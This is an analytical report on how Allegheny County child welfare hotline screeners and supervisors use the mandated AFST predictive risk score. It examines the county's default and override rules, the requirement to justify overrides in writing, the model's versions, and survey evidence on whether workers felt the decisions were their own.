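# Child Welfare Screeners and Caseworkers Using Mandated Risk Scores: Overrides, Justification and Ownership of the Decision

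## How a hotline decision is made and where the score enters

When a child protection agency receives a report that a child may be abused or neglected, a staff member decides whether to send an investigator to the family. In some agencies, staff now see a risk score while they decide. The score comes from a predictive risk model, a statistical model that uses administrative records to estimate how likely a later event is. Agencies describe such scores as support for professional judgement, but they also attach rules to them. Staff may have to run the score before they can finish a decision, and a very high score may trigger a default decision that stands unless a supervisor changes it. Few researchers have asked workers directly whether they still regard decisions made under these rules as their own and feel answerable for them.

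Much of the evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, its hotline staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which shows them a score from 1 to 20. Researchers have also studied workers in Colorado, Wisconsin, Queensland and Japan. Some agencies use structured scoring tools, an older method in which a worker fills in a form with fixed items by hand to get a risk level or score.

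### From the phone call to the decision

Suppose a teacher phones the Allegheny County hotline about two siblings who come to school hungry and in dirty clothes. The call screener takes down the allegation and the names of the children, the suspected adult and anyone else connected with them. The agency calls this report a referral. According to a review of research on predictive models by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the screening unit then checks the details with the caller and against official records, adds other relevant members of the household, and looks up all the names in the county's Data Warehouse, a store of linked records from many public services. Anyone the county already knows has an ID number. According to the department's *Ethical Analysis* (2017), that number lets staff link health records, court records and earlier welfare contacts at once.

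Chouldechova and colleagues (2018) describe screeners rating each case from 1 to 3 for risk and again from 1 to 3 for the severity of the safety threat. The screener generates the AFST score only when the referral has complete information on the people, the risk, the safety concerns and the allegations. A screener who keeps to that order has listened to the teacher, read the records and rated the case before seeing the score.

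Generating the score takes one click. Every child in the household gets a score, but staff see only the highest. In an example from Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), one sibling scores 12 and the other 16, and the screen shows 16. Screeners cannot change a score by hand, but they can report one that looks wrong. Some referrals get no score because the county has nothing beyond age, address and similar details on anyone involved. In April 2017, this happened with about one referral in ten.

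The screener then recommends screening the referral in, which sends it for investigation, or screening it out, which closes it without one. The department states that only call screening supervisors make the final decision, and that they weigh the caller's account, the records, the score and the screener's recommendation. A typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes to process. In April 2019 the unit had 23 screener positions, with as few as 4 people on duty on a weekend evening and as many as 15 on a weekday afternoon.

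If the supervisor screens in the siblings' referral, a caseworker investigates. In Allegheny County, the caseworker never sees the score, and neither does the court if the case gets that far. The score may be part of the reason for the investigation, but it doesn't directly influence the caseworker's findings. Questions about who owns a scored decision in the county therefore concern the screener and the supervisor.

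They are also limited to one class of referral. Pennsylvania distinguishes Child Protective Services referrals, which the county must investigate at once, from General Protective Services referrals, which it may investigate or dismiss. According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017), the first kind involves allegations that appear to meet the legal definition of child abuse, such as physical or sexual abuse, while the second sometimes indicates serious trouble and sometimes poverty. The teacher's call about hungry children would ordinarily be a General Protective Services referral. The department counted 11,751 of the 15,768 referrals that the county received in 2017 as General Protective Services, about three in four. The law already settles whether to investigate the rest, so a score could not change that decision.

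### What the score predicts

The AFST estimates how likely a court is to order the child's removal from home within two years of the referral. Scores from 1 to 20 rank those estimates. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), which covers the tool's second version, reports that each score covers five percent of the ranked child-referral records, so a child who scores 20 is in the top five percent for predicted removal. In the test data for that version, about 55 percent of referrals with a score of 20 ended in removal within two years.

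The developers built the second version from 82,211 records of referrals made between April 2010 and July 2014, with one record for each child on each referral. They trained and tested the model on the 45,801 records in which the county had investigated, so it estimates what would happen if the county screened the child in. The method kept 126 of 451 candidate variables, including the number of referrals about the child in the past 90 days, the months a parent spent in the county jail in the past year, and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth. The model uses the category of the allegation, such as neglect or truancy, but not the teacher's description of the siblings.

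This is why a high score doesn't necessarily mean immediate danger, or a low score safety. A toddler alone in a flat tonight may belong to a family with few public records and score low, or get no score. A teenager whose parents have a long history with the jail and the child welfare system may score 19 on a minor complaint. A screener who thinks the first case is urgent and the second trivial isn't contradicting the model, because she is judging present safety, while the model estimates the likelihood of a legal event within two years. The county's wording can blur this distinction. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current public page on the tool, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years.

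The department and its critics disagree about how well removal stands in for harm. The department argues that removal is "reasonably independent" of the child welfare agency because a judge orders it after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. The American Civil Liberties Union objected in 2021 that a tool trained on an agency's history may repeat the biases in that history. Project Milk Carton's *The Number That Knocks* (2026), a newsletter investigation hostile to these models, makes the same objection to the AFST, arguing that it has learned which children the agency tends to take. The judge is a real check, but rules only on families that the agency has investigated and brought to court, so removal is only partly independent of the agency.

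Vaithianathan and colleagues concede that the worry is valid, and they tested the score against hospital records. The odds of a hospital encounter for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high after referrals that the second version would flag as high-risk as after other referrals. The ratio for injuries of all kinds was 1.73. They used cancer as a placebo, because none of the family circumstances the model measures should cause it, and found no strong link across all children. Among children who were not Black, however, the cancer ratio was 1.68, with a confidence interval entirely above 1, slightly higher than the 1.60 for abusive injury in the same group. The score does track something beyond the agency's own habits, but the placebo result makes it harder to say that this is specifically abuse.

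The target has changed once since the tool went live. Version 1, used from August 2016 to November 2018, had two models. One predicted removal, and the other predicted re-referral, meaning a new report about the child within two years after the county had screened the first referral out. Staff saw the highest score across both models and all the children. Vaithianathan and colleagues give several reasons for dropping the re-referral model. A child could score high because parents in a custody dispute kept phoning the hotline about each other. Referral is also the most racially disproportionate step in the system, so a model of future referrals over-represented Black children. Screening staff found that high-scoring cases often did not seem to warrant investigation, and the hospital data showed no added value over the removal model.

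Version 2 went live in December 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. It predicted only removal, added birth records, left out public benefit records and most of the behavioural health fields, and for the first time used the allegation as a predictor. Screeners had historically relied heavily on the allegation, so anyone who departed from a Version 1 score could cite an important fact that the model left out. With Version 2, the only information screeners had beyond the model's inputs was the detail and credibility of the caller's story. A third version followed, and the department's 2024 review plots Version 3 scores for referrals from July 2019 onwards.

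Version 2 was moderately accurate by the usual measure. Given a random referral that led to removal and a random one that did not, the model ranked the first higher about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The developers had reported 77 to 78 percent for Version 1, but that figure was inflated because siblings appeared in both the training and test data. The department later put Version 1's figure at 70 percent.

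### Discretion and felt ownership

Before 2016 the county used no assessment tool at the hotline. Screeners reviewed the records they could find and passed them to the supervisor, and the two used their judgement. The room that rules leave workers to decide for themselves is called discretion, and the standard account of it comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) he used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for teachers, police officers, social workers and others who deal directly with the public and have substantial discretion in how they do it. Legislators and managers write the policy, but these workers have too many cases and too little information to apply it as written, so they develop routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these routines, taken together, are the policy that the public experiences.

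Allegheny County's old records fit his description fairly well. When the model's developers scored past referrals, they found that staff had screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, of which one percent led to removal within two years, and had screened out one in four of the children whom the model ranked highest. No rule required either pattern. The risk levels come from the model's own ranking, which favours the model in this comparison, but half of the top-ranked children whom the county did screen in went into foster care within two years. The county adopted the AFST partly to reduce this variation. One of its stated aims was to make screeners' use of data more consistent, which to some extent reduces their individual discretion.

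Lipsky did not expect rules to abolish discretion. He thought workers' situations were too complicated for a fixed programme and called for a response to the particular person. Another reason was that discretion supports workers' self-regard. If he was right, a tool that narrows discretion may change how workers see their jobs even where it improves their decisions.

Felt ownership is a worker's sense that a particular decision came from their own judgement and that they answer for it. A worker can feel one without the other. For example, a supervisor may feel that the computer chose and still expect to take the blame if a child is hurt.

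Feeling that a decision is one's own is separate from legal responsibility, which law and agency rules assign regardless of what anyone feels. In Allegheny County the supervisor has the authority to decide, yet the screener who recommended closing the siblings' referral may be the one who feels responsible for it. Ownership also differs from trust in the tool. A worker can believe the scores are accurate or useful and still regard every decision as her own, as a doctor who trusts a blood test does. Agreement with the score doesn't establish who owns the decision either. A supervisor who screens in a referral with a score of 17 may have relied on the teacher's account alone or gone along with the number, and the database entry will be the same. Researchers can count agreement in the records of thousands of referrals, but they generally have to ask workers about ownership.

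### What "mandated" means

An agency can require a score in weaker or stronger senses, and the AFST combines several of them. Screeners and supervisors must generate the score before they finalise a screening decision. For most referrals, that is the only requirement. Vaithianathan and colleagues put the share of these referrals at 72 percent under Version 2. Staff see the number on a bar that runs from green to red, but county policy makes no recommendation, so a supervisor can disagree with the score without breaking any rule.

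Scores at either end of the scale set a default, the screening decision that the system enters unless someone with authority changes it. A high-risk protocol sets the default to screen in and a low-risk protocol sets it to screen out, but each applies only if the children's ages meet certain conditions. In 2019 the high-risk protocol covered 24 percent of referrals and the low-risk protocol covered 4 percent. Departing from a default is called an override, and a supervisor who overrides the high-risk default has to justify it in writing. When a protocol applies, staff see its name instead of the numerical score, so the supervisor has the least information about the score when it most constrains her decision.

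The choice between these designs affects how much workers feel the decision is their own. A worker who is shown a score makes the decision herself and may consult the score. If the system sets a default, a decision already exists and she either accepts or overrides it. Accepting it takes less work, and she can do so without forming her own judgement.

With structured scoring tools, the worker answers the items on a form and so helps determine the result. About two thirds of American states use a version of one family of these forms, called Structured Decision Making, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services. With the AFST, the worker enters the names and the allegations, and the model takes the rest from the records.

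### Where the tools stand in October 2026

Allegheny County still presents the AFST as in use. In April 2024 its human services department listed Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties, Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas, among the places with similar decision aids. The AFST's developers also built Douglas County's model, which likewise predicts removal within two years. Los Angeles tried a tool called the Risk Stratification Model in three offices and by late 2024 had decided to keep and expand it, according to a later instalment of Project Milk Carton's *The Number that Knocks* (2026). The first instalment describes a New York City model with 279 variables and claims that even caseworkers never learn it exists. If the claim is accurate, those caseworkers have no score to follow or resist, and they could still feel that they own their decisions while the model influences which cases get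 attention. Other agencies have withdrawn their tools. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reports that only a handful of agencies currently use such tools.

The federal government is trying to raise that number. On 28 May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the part of the US health department that funds child welfare programmes, offered $6 million for pilots. Counties have run the best-known American tools so far, and Assistant Secretary Alex Adams said in *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026) that he wanted to support the same work at state level. ACF's funding notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026, HHS-2026-ACF-ACYF-CA-0037), therefore limits applications to state, territorial and tribal agencies. It provides for ten awards of $400,000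 to $600,000 over three years. Among preferred projects, it lists hotline intake first, followed by systems that flag high-risk cases during investigations.

Ten of the 21 applications won funding. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (13 August 2026) lists the winners as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Only some of them plan to score hotline calls; others will work on foster placements or on cutting paperwork. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* describes a platform to inform decisions about intervention, placement and reunification, so caseworkers as well as screeners would see model output. The pilots were due to begin on 30 September 2026, so it is too early for evidence on how they affect staff.

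Officials have been quick to say that staff will still make the decisions. Adams told StateScoop that the projects "focus on decision support, not decision making". In Tulsa Today's *OKDHS Secures $600K Federal Grant* (2026), Oklahoma's child welfare director, Michael Williams, promised that data would never replace the experience and judgement of his staff, and hoped it would make their decisions quicker. Allegheny County used much the same language in 2019, when it already required staff to run the score and let the highest scores set a default. An agency can give this assurance however strongly it mandates the score. More will depend on each recipient's duty, under the Administration for Children and Families notice, to explain how it will establish and evaluate its risk thresholds and what opportunities it will leave for "clinical overrides".

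## The written rules on defaults, overrides and reasons

Since 2017, Allegheny County has set out what staff may do with an AFST score in a series of documents. Under all of them, a supervisor can always depart from the score. The documents differ on how binding a high score is, partly because the county changed its rules and partly because it described them loosely.

### Which scores set a default

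Version 1's rule covered only the highest scores. *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017) describes a threshold above which screeners had to accept a referral for investigation unless a supervisor overrode the requirement. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives the threshold as a score of 18 in its 2024 research review.

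Only the removal model's score could trigger the mandatory screen-in default. Staff saw the higher of Version 1's removal and re-referral scores, so two referrals could both show 19 and fall under different rules. If the 19 came from the removal model, staff also saw an alert reading "mandatory screen-in". If it came from the re-referral model and the removal score was only 12, they saw a "high" classification, which set no default.

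The developers chose the cut-off to identify deaths and near-deaths from abuse, because these mattered most to the county's leaders. Applied to past referrals, it flagged 60 of the 123 in their sample that involved such a case. This result is weaker than it sounds, because many of the injuries came before the referral or at the same time, and the injury followed by more than 50 days in only 18 referrals. The developers treated these cases as markers of high-risk families and did not claim that an investigation would have prevented them. Although the rule was based on this small group, it applied to 24 percent of all referrals.

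Version 2 replaced the "mandatory screen-in" with the high-risk protocol, which takes the children's ages into account. It also added the low-risk protocol, which the county had widened by April 2024.

| Rules | Default to screen in | Default to screen out |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (August 2016 to November 2018) | Removal score of 18 or more | None |
| Version 2, as described in April 2019 | Score of 18 or more, with a child under 16 on the referral | Score of 10 or less, with every child aged 12 or over |
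| Rules described in April 2024 | Score of 18 or more, with a child under 16 in the household | Score of 12 or less, with every child aged 7 or over |

Sources disagree on the age limit for the high-risk protocol. In their 2019 report, Vaithianathan and colleagues define it as a child "age 16 years or younger", but the message staff see on screen gives it as "under age 16". The county's documents from 2019 and 2024 also use the lower limit. The difference determines whether there is a default for a household whose only child is 16.

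The low-risk change affects more families. In 2019, if a household had children aged 8 and 10 and a score of 12, the supervisor saw the score and had full discretion. Under the 2024 rules, the software enters a screen-out for that household, and she has to override it if she wants an investigator to visit.

### Who may override, and what they must write

The county's documents describe the supervisor's role differently. In 2017, Vaithianathan and colleagues gave the screener and supervisor "joint discretion" over General Protective Services referrals, but let only the supervisor override a mandatory screen-in. In 2019, Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote that only supervisors made screening decisions. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, also from 2019, states that the flag does not oblige "the call-screener and/or supervisor"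 to screen in. The 2024 review gives intake supervisors the power to override.

These accounts are consistent if the joint discretion described in 2017 refers to the conversation between the screener and the supervisor. In the 2017 flow chart, the screener consults the supervisor just before the decision. A screener can argue for closing a referral with a score of 19, but only the supervisor can change the default.

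The word "mandatory" caused more confusion. Allegheny County Department of Human Services stated in an older version of its web page on the tool that the county "must" investigate calls that reached the threshold. Yet staff were taught in the Version 1 training that the tool did not mandate any response and that they could screen out high scores. Screeners who had taken that training could then see an alert containing the word "mandatory". By 2019 the county was putting the term in quotation marks and explaining that supervisors could override it. The most consistent reading is that screeners had to follow the rule unless a supervisor overrode it.

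The justification requirement seems to cover only the high-risk default, since the county describes an override for the low-risk protocol but doesn't mention a written justification. If practice matches the documents, a supervisor must explain closing a high-scoring referral, but not investigating a low-scoring family or accepting the high-risk default. If she overrides the high-risk default and the child later comes to harm, the file will contain her reasons for not investigating.

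The county says it documents and reviews all overrides of the high-risk default, but it does not say who reviews them or what happens when a reason is unconvincing. In 2024 it planned to give screeners individual feedback on when overriding the algorithm improves or weakens their decisions.

In 2019 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services gave a rather odd explanation for its defaults. It described them as "nudges", adopted out of concern that the score would have too much power over decisions. A default gives a score more power than showing the score alone, so the explanation makes sense only if the alternative was to investigate every high-scoring referral automatically. Although the county wanted supervisors to remain free to disagree with the model, it regretted in the same passage that the nudges had produced only "minimal additional concurrence", and it was considering a stronger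 approach for very high and very low scores.

Requiring a written reason could serve to make a supervisor think the case through, or simply to make disagreement more work. In its 2019 account, the county describes the written reason as a condition of departing from the default, which is closer to the second aim. In its 2024 review, the county acknowledges that some screeners were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required.

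Staff can also postpone the decision on whether to investigate by ordering a field screen, which is a visit to check on the child. Before the AFST, the county could not close a General Protective Services referral involving a child aged 6 or younger without one. When the tool went live, the county lowered that age to 3. It also began to require field screens for children in home or online schooling, and for a family's fourth referral in two years if the county had not investigated any of the earlier ones. Staff can order one in any other case where they want more information, so a supervisor who doubts a high score can have someone check on the child before she decides.

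The county changed the field-screen rules and introduced the score at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023) reports combined results for the AFST "and surrounding policy and practice changes".

### Who sees the score, and when

Screeners rate a referral for risk and safety before they run the tool, and the training followed the same order. Trainers presented a real referral with the names removed and had the group discuss what they would decide, then revealed the score and asked whether it changed anything. This order gives the screener her own judgement to compare with the score. It also leaves a record of that judgement, provided that she doesn't later change her ratings to match the score.

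At first the county also divided the work between screener and model. It left the allegation out of Version 1 because it reasoned that the model was best at assessing long-term risk and that the screener could assess the current allegation herself. Staff learned in training that the score did not reflect the allegation. They then asked the county to include the allegation in Version 2, and the county agreed because this gave staff more confidence in the score. The score now overlapped with the part of the case that the county had reserved for their judgement.

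The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported in 2017 that the county withheld the score from investigators "so as not to bias them". An investigator who knows that a family scored 19 may read ordinary mess as neglect, or hesitate to report that she found nothing wrong. Trainers told hotline staff not to mention scores when discussing a referral with workers who might investigate it. An investigator may still guess that the score was high if she receives a thin complaint about a family with a long history.

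The county considered relaxing this rule in 2019 because it thought too many high-risk families still received no services after an investigation, or were given the wrong priority. It planned to explore whether to share the score with the manager who sets response times or with investigative supervisors. It also planned to explore whether the score could replace a risk assessment that the state requires. It recognised that wider use might give one method too much weight or reinforce the agency's own habits. In April 2024 the score was still restricted to the hotline.

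The county's approach to explaining the model is less clear. The developers published the variables in both early versions and offered the weights for Version 1 on request. *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection*, a later account by Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, lists "transparency by design" among the reasons for the project's success. When choosing a method in 2017, the developers tested a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It appeared more accurate, but they said its main drawback was its lack of transparency to users. Even so, the county acknowledged in its 2024 review that staff had little understanding of how the tool calculated its scores. The review draws on interviews in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, by Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, in which screeners did not know what data the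 tool used or how it weighted them.

There is a case for withholding the weights from screeners. A screener can't type in a score, but she can add people to the referral, and since Version 2 the type of allegation has also affected the score. If she knew the weights, she could choose entries that pushed a family over or under a threshold, and the score would then only reflect her own opinion.

The justification requirement supports the opposite case. Suppose a supervisor wants to close a referral because the father's jail record is old. To write a good reason, she needs to know how much that record contributed to the score and whether the model accounted for its age. Otherwise, she can't tell whether she is correcting an error or discounting the record twice for its age. The county's 2024 plans included a training module on the science behind the tool, which would help even if staff couldn't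 see the exact weights.

### The ethical review and the county's reply

Before the launch, the county commissioned an ethical review from Tim Dare (Auckland) and Eileen Gambrill (Berkeley). Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) contains the review and the county's reply. The county calls the reviewers an independent team, but the developers' 2017 report lists both of them in the consortium that won the contract to build the tool. Their arguments may still be sound.

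Dare and Gambrill mainly argue that the AFST should be judged against existing practice, because hotline staff already make these decisions and make mistakes. They think predictive models make fewer errors than forms filled in by hand, and fewer than even very good professionals relying on experience. They find it hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate instrument available. They conclude that the tool is ethically appropriate, subject to conditions on training, access to the scores, monitoring, and the quality of the help that families receive afterwards.

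Even if models are generally more accurate than professionals, that doesn't settle when a supervisor should override the score in a particular case. It does seem to count against overriding, because she will usually do better to follow a model that is more accurate than she is. But the comparison concerns predictions, such as whether a court will remove the child within two years, and she has to decide whether this call needs an investigation. She has also heard details that the model doesn't use, so the most accurate decision may come from a person who knows both those details and the score.

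Because any model will misclassify some families, the reviewers recommend that experienced staff judge how to respond when it identifies a family as at risk. They also want training against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. They give mandated home visits after high scores as an example of an opportunity for professional judgement. On that view, a rule could require an investigation and still leave room for professional judgement, because the investigator would exercise it at the family's home.

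The county promised something different in its reply, writing that under its official policy the score is only an additional piece of information and should never override workers' clinical judgement about whether to investigate. This protects the judgement of the screener and supervisor, before anyone visits. It is also harder to reconcile with a "mandatory screen-in", because the report is screened in on its score unless the supervisor overrides it and gives reasons.

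### A truant teenager under three sets of rules

Suppose a school reports that a 15-year-old boy has missed 30 days of class. He has no siblings at home, and nobody alleges violence or hunger. His family has a long history with child protection, and he scores 19. The screener rates both risk and safety threat as low. The referral falls under General Protective Services, and none of the field-screen rules applies.

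Under the high-risk protocol, the screener runs the tool and sees the protocol message, and the software enters a screen-in. If the screener recommends closing the referral instead, she discusses it with her supervisor. If the supervisor agrees, she changes the entry to a screen-out and writes her justification. If the supervisor leaves the entry alone, an investigator visits the family.

If the boy's case went to an agency that treats the score as advice to a team, the team would hear about the absences, the family's history and the score of 19, then decide what to do. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied workers in Douglas County, Colorado, who discuss scores in this way. The score sets no default, so there is nothing to override. The agency's ordinary procedure determines who approves the decision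 and what goes into the file.

The third case puts the boy back in Allegheny County in July 2016, the month before the AFST went live. The screener reviews the same records without a score and takes them to her supervisor, who makes the decision. These rules can still apply today if the county has too little data on a family to produce a score.

| | Default with override | Advisory score in a team meeting | No score |
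|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Screener rates the case, runs the tool and recommends; supervisor accepts or changes the default | Team discusses the case and the score and decides | Screener reviews the records and recommends; supervisor decides |
| Who signs | Supervisor | Whoever approves screening decisions at that agency | Supervisor |
| Who writes reasons about the score | Supervisor, if she screens the boy out | Nobody, unless the agency has a separate rule | Nobody |

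County data from before the AFST show that staff already recorded reasons for screening referrals out, for example that the allegation did not meet the legal definition of maltreatment. Those reasons describe the call, whereas a justification for an override has to explain why the agency should depart from the default set by the score, even if the supervisor's grounds are the same as they would have been in July 2016, before the AFST.

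Once the boy turns 16, the high-risk protocol no longer applies if there is no younger child in the household. The supervisor sees the score of 19 on the coloured bar but can close the referral without an override. Under Version 1, a removal score of 19 would have triggered the mandatory screen-in before or after his birthday.

Cases like his often cause disagreement. The county explained in 2019 that many of the children whose high-risk defaults supervisors override are older, with allegations that do not feel like abuse or neglect to screening staff. It maintained that the model's high rankings were correct, because hospital records showed that these children faced a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. The county wondered whether it could direct these teenagers to other kinds of support. Until it can, the supervisor has to choose between opening a child protection investigation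 over missed school and screening out a boy who may well be in danger, though the 2017 flow chart tells staff to give screened-out families information about other services.

### Enforcement in practice

The county has described one serious breakdown of these rules. In late 2017, with calls rising and colleagues leaving or on medical leave, screening staff began sorting referrals into three piles by how serious the allegations sounded, without running the AFST. Some of the referrals they had judged not serious turned out, a week or two later, to have high scores. The rule requiring a score before a final decision was in force throughout. Frontline managers did not report the problem, and the county admitted that it had no monitoring to detect it and was lucky to find out. It then gave the unit extra support and began to track how long each referral waited for a score and a decision.

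That tracking can show that staff ran a score late, but not that a supervisor accepted a default without thinking. Someone would have to read the written reasons to notice a supervisor who uses the same stock sentence for every override. The county's promise to review overrides doesn't show how closely anyone reviews them, or whether supervisors expect trouble if they override too often.

The county's 2019 question-and-answer document includes the question of whether caseworkers will be afraid to "defy the score". The county answers that supervisors have full discretion and points out that they often screen out referrals with mandatory scores. This is good evidence that supervisors can reject a score, but a supervisor may do so and still be afraid of what will happen if she is wrong.

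## What screeners said when the tool was introduced

The earliest evidence on what staff thought of the score is in *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), by Hornby Zeller Associates, a consultancy the county hired before the launch. In July 2016, the month before the AFST went live, the firm interviewed 3 administrators, 8 supervisors and 12 call screeners. It surveyed call screeners online about two months after the launch, when 16 of 21 answered, and again in spring 2017, when 18 answered. Between the surveys, it interviewed a dozen people inside and outside the department, including a family court judge.

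The survey questions covered training, ease of use, confidence in the score and how often screeners used it. They did not cover whether a decision felt like the screener's own, whether she expected to be held accountable for it, or whether she felt free to disagree with the score. Neither survey went to supervisors, although they made the final decisions and only they could override a mandatory screen-in. The evidence on whether staff felt ownership of decisions is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from short written comments.

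The county also had an interest in the results. Its staff and the tool's developers attended the February 2017 meeting that led to the second survey, which was meant to take account of improvements to the software. The office had only about 21 screeners, so some may have wondered whether a manager would recognise their comments. Both circumstances make polite answers more likely, so the critical comments probably deserve more weight than the praise.

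### A new role along with the score

Screeners' role in decisions also changed when the tool was launched in August 2016, so any comparison of the office before and after has to allow for both changes. Before the launch, screeners' formal task was to gather information, and supervisors made the decisions, though screeners told the firm that they discussed reports with their supervisor and often gave their opinion. Under the new procedure, screeners also rated each referral and recommended a decision, which the supervisor approved or changed. Administrators wanted this shift, and one of the six goals they gave the firm was to increase the number of people making screening decisions.

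Screeners may therefore have gained a say in the decision at the same time as they received a score. If a screener felt more responsible for closed referrals in 2017 than in 2015, her new duty to recommend could explain that, even if the score on its own made her feel less responsible. Supervisors may have lost some say, because they had been deciding from a screener's facts and now reviewed a screener's recommendation along with the score. If a supervisor felt less ownership in 2017, the screener's new role might be the reason, rather than the model. Because the county made both changes at once, asking staff how they felt before and after the launch could not separate the two effects.

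The shift may have been smaller in practice than on paper. Screeners had already been giving their opinions, and in 2017 one respondent still described the job in the old way, as giving the supervisor information to make the decision. The shift is also easy to miss. Oh's Harvard undergraduate thesis on the AFST, *An Ethical and Technical Evaluation of the Use of Machine Learning Models* (2020), describes the process as mostly unchanged apart from the extra step of running the score, and assumes that screeners already rated families for safety. Hornby Zeller Associates, however, list both the ratings and the recommendations as new.

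### Understanding and confidence

In spring 2017, 17 of the 18 screeners (94 percent) agreed that they understood what the score predicted. The same number said they understood how it should inform decisions, and 16 (89 percent) said they understood the data behind it. All 17 who answered the question about preparation felt adequately prepared to use the tool.

These are screeners' ratings of their own understanding, which the firm did not test. An employee on one of the department's quality and analytics teams said that staff needed frequent reminders that the score was not about the current allegation, "because people forget". The evaluators themselves later wrote that the score takes the current allegation into account, which Version 1 did not. Another employee said that staff were used to "risk" meaning an imminent danger of serious harm, whereas the tool estimated the likelihood of a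 later referral or placement. A screener could therefore sincerely agree that she understood the score while having the wrong kind of risk in mind.

Confidence was much lower. Nine of the 18 (50 percent) were confident that the tool could accurately assess the risk of placement or re-referral, and 11 (61 percent) were confident in the research behind it. Fifteen (83 percent) had at least occasionally seen a score that seemed inaccurate given what they knew of the family, and nobody chose "never".

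Some of those scores may have been wrong for technical reasons. Duplicated ID numbers caused problems until the county fixed them in November 2016, and the survey question set no time limit, so screeners may have been describing scores from before the fix. Other complaints concerned the design. One screener said that the score "frequently has nothing to do with what is actually going on", which is a fairly accurate description of Version 1. Another said that the tool could not take into account that services were improving a family's situation.

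Screeners who objected in this way had evidently formed their own view of the family, because they were comparing it with the score. This is some evidence that they had not let the model replace their judgement, but it doesn't show that they acted on their doubts when they made their recommendations.

### Recommendations formed before the score

Both surveys asked how often screeners used the tool to inform their recommendations, excluding mandatory screen-ins, and what effect the tool would have on screening practice.

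| Answer | Autumn 2016 (16 screeners) | Spring 2017 (18 screeners) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the score always or almost always | 7 (44%) | 7 (39%) |
| Uses it sometimes | 4 (25%) | 6 (33%) |
| Uses it rarely or never | 5 (31%) | 5 (28%) |
| Expects it to strengthen practice | 7 (44%) | 8 (44%) |
| Expects no effect | 8 (50%) | 8 (44%) |
| Expects it to weaken practice | 1 (6%) | 2 (11%) |

The evaluation describes a shift in use between the surveys, but the counts hardly changed. Each screener accounts for about six percentage points, and the firm changed the wording of some answers. The share of screeners expecting no effect fell from 50 to 44 percent, but the number was eight both times. The report's percentages also need checking against its appendix. According to the executive summary, 70 percent of screeners with an opinion on the thermometer graphic, which displays the score, found it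 of little or no help, but the appendix counts show that seven of those ten found it somewhat or very helpful.

Three of the screeners who did not use the score said they had formed their recommendation before running it. Their answers are the closest in the evaluation to a claim that the decision was the worker's own. The procedure encourages screeners to form a view early, because they rate the referral before they run the score. The score could still influence what happened next, since the supervisor saw it alongside the recommendation.

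Many screeners said they appreciated the score because it helped validate their decision. A screener who uses it this way has made up her mind before seeing it, so the recommendation is hers. But she may rely on the reassurance, and feel more exposed when the score doesn't match her judgment. One respondent asked the county to stop locking the risk and safety ratings once the score appeared, so that screeners could adjust their recommendations later. That person may have wanted to correct mistakes, or to make the ratings match the score.

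Asked what they did when a score looked wrong, nine screeners said they told a supervisor, three said they went back to the records, one relied on research already done, and one contacted technical staff. The answers don't show why screeners went to a supervisor. A screener may have wanted to argue for her own reading of the family, or to hand the problem to someone else so that she no longer had to answer for it. She may also have just been following procedure, which included consulting a supervisor, who had the final say.

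After a high score, eleven of the 18 screeners rarely or never searched the case management system again, and eleven rarely or never searched the Data Warehouse again. Most explained that they had already searched. It is unclear how thoroughly they had searched, because before the launch some screeners checked the warehouse for nearly every report and others for fewer than half. One screener gave a different reason, that "the score stands for what is pulled". If the screener meant that the score made it unnecessary to read the records, they were relying on the model for part of the review and had less basis for an independent recommendation.

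### Low use as a problem to fix

Hornby Zeller Associates suggested that some screeners expected no effect because the unit already based its decisions on good practice and the tool now reinforced them. This is possible, but a screener may also expect no effect because she intends to ignore the score. Some comments point that way, with screeners saying that decisions still depended on what the caller alleged. Others thought the mandatory screen-ins would change practice. Before the launch, one administrator had worried that the rule would screen in calls where nothing the caller said suggested a need for an investigation.

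The firm recommended that the county "increase user buy-in". It suggested, for example, a target that by the end of March 2018, 85 percent of screeners would report using the tool always or almost always to inform their recommendations, up from 39 percent in spring 2017. A target like this would have made the survey unreliable, because screeners would have known which answer their managers wanted. It also fits poorly with the county's promise that the score was only an additional piece of information, because a screener who reached a firm conclusion from the call and the records without using the tool would have counted against the target.

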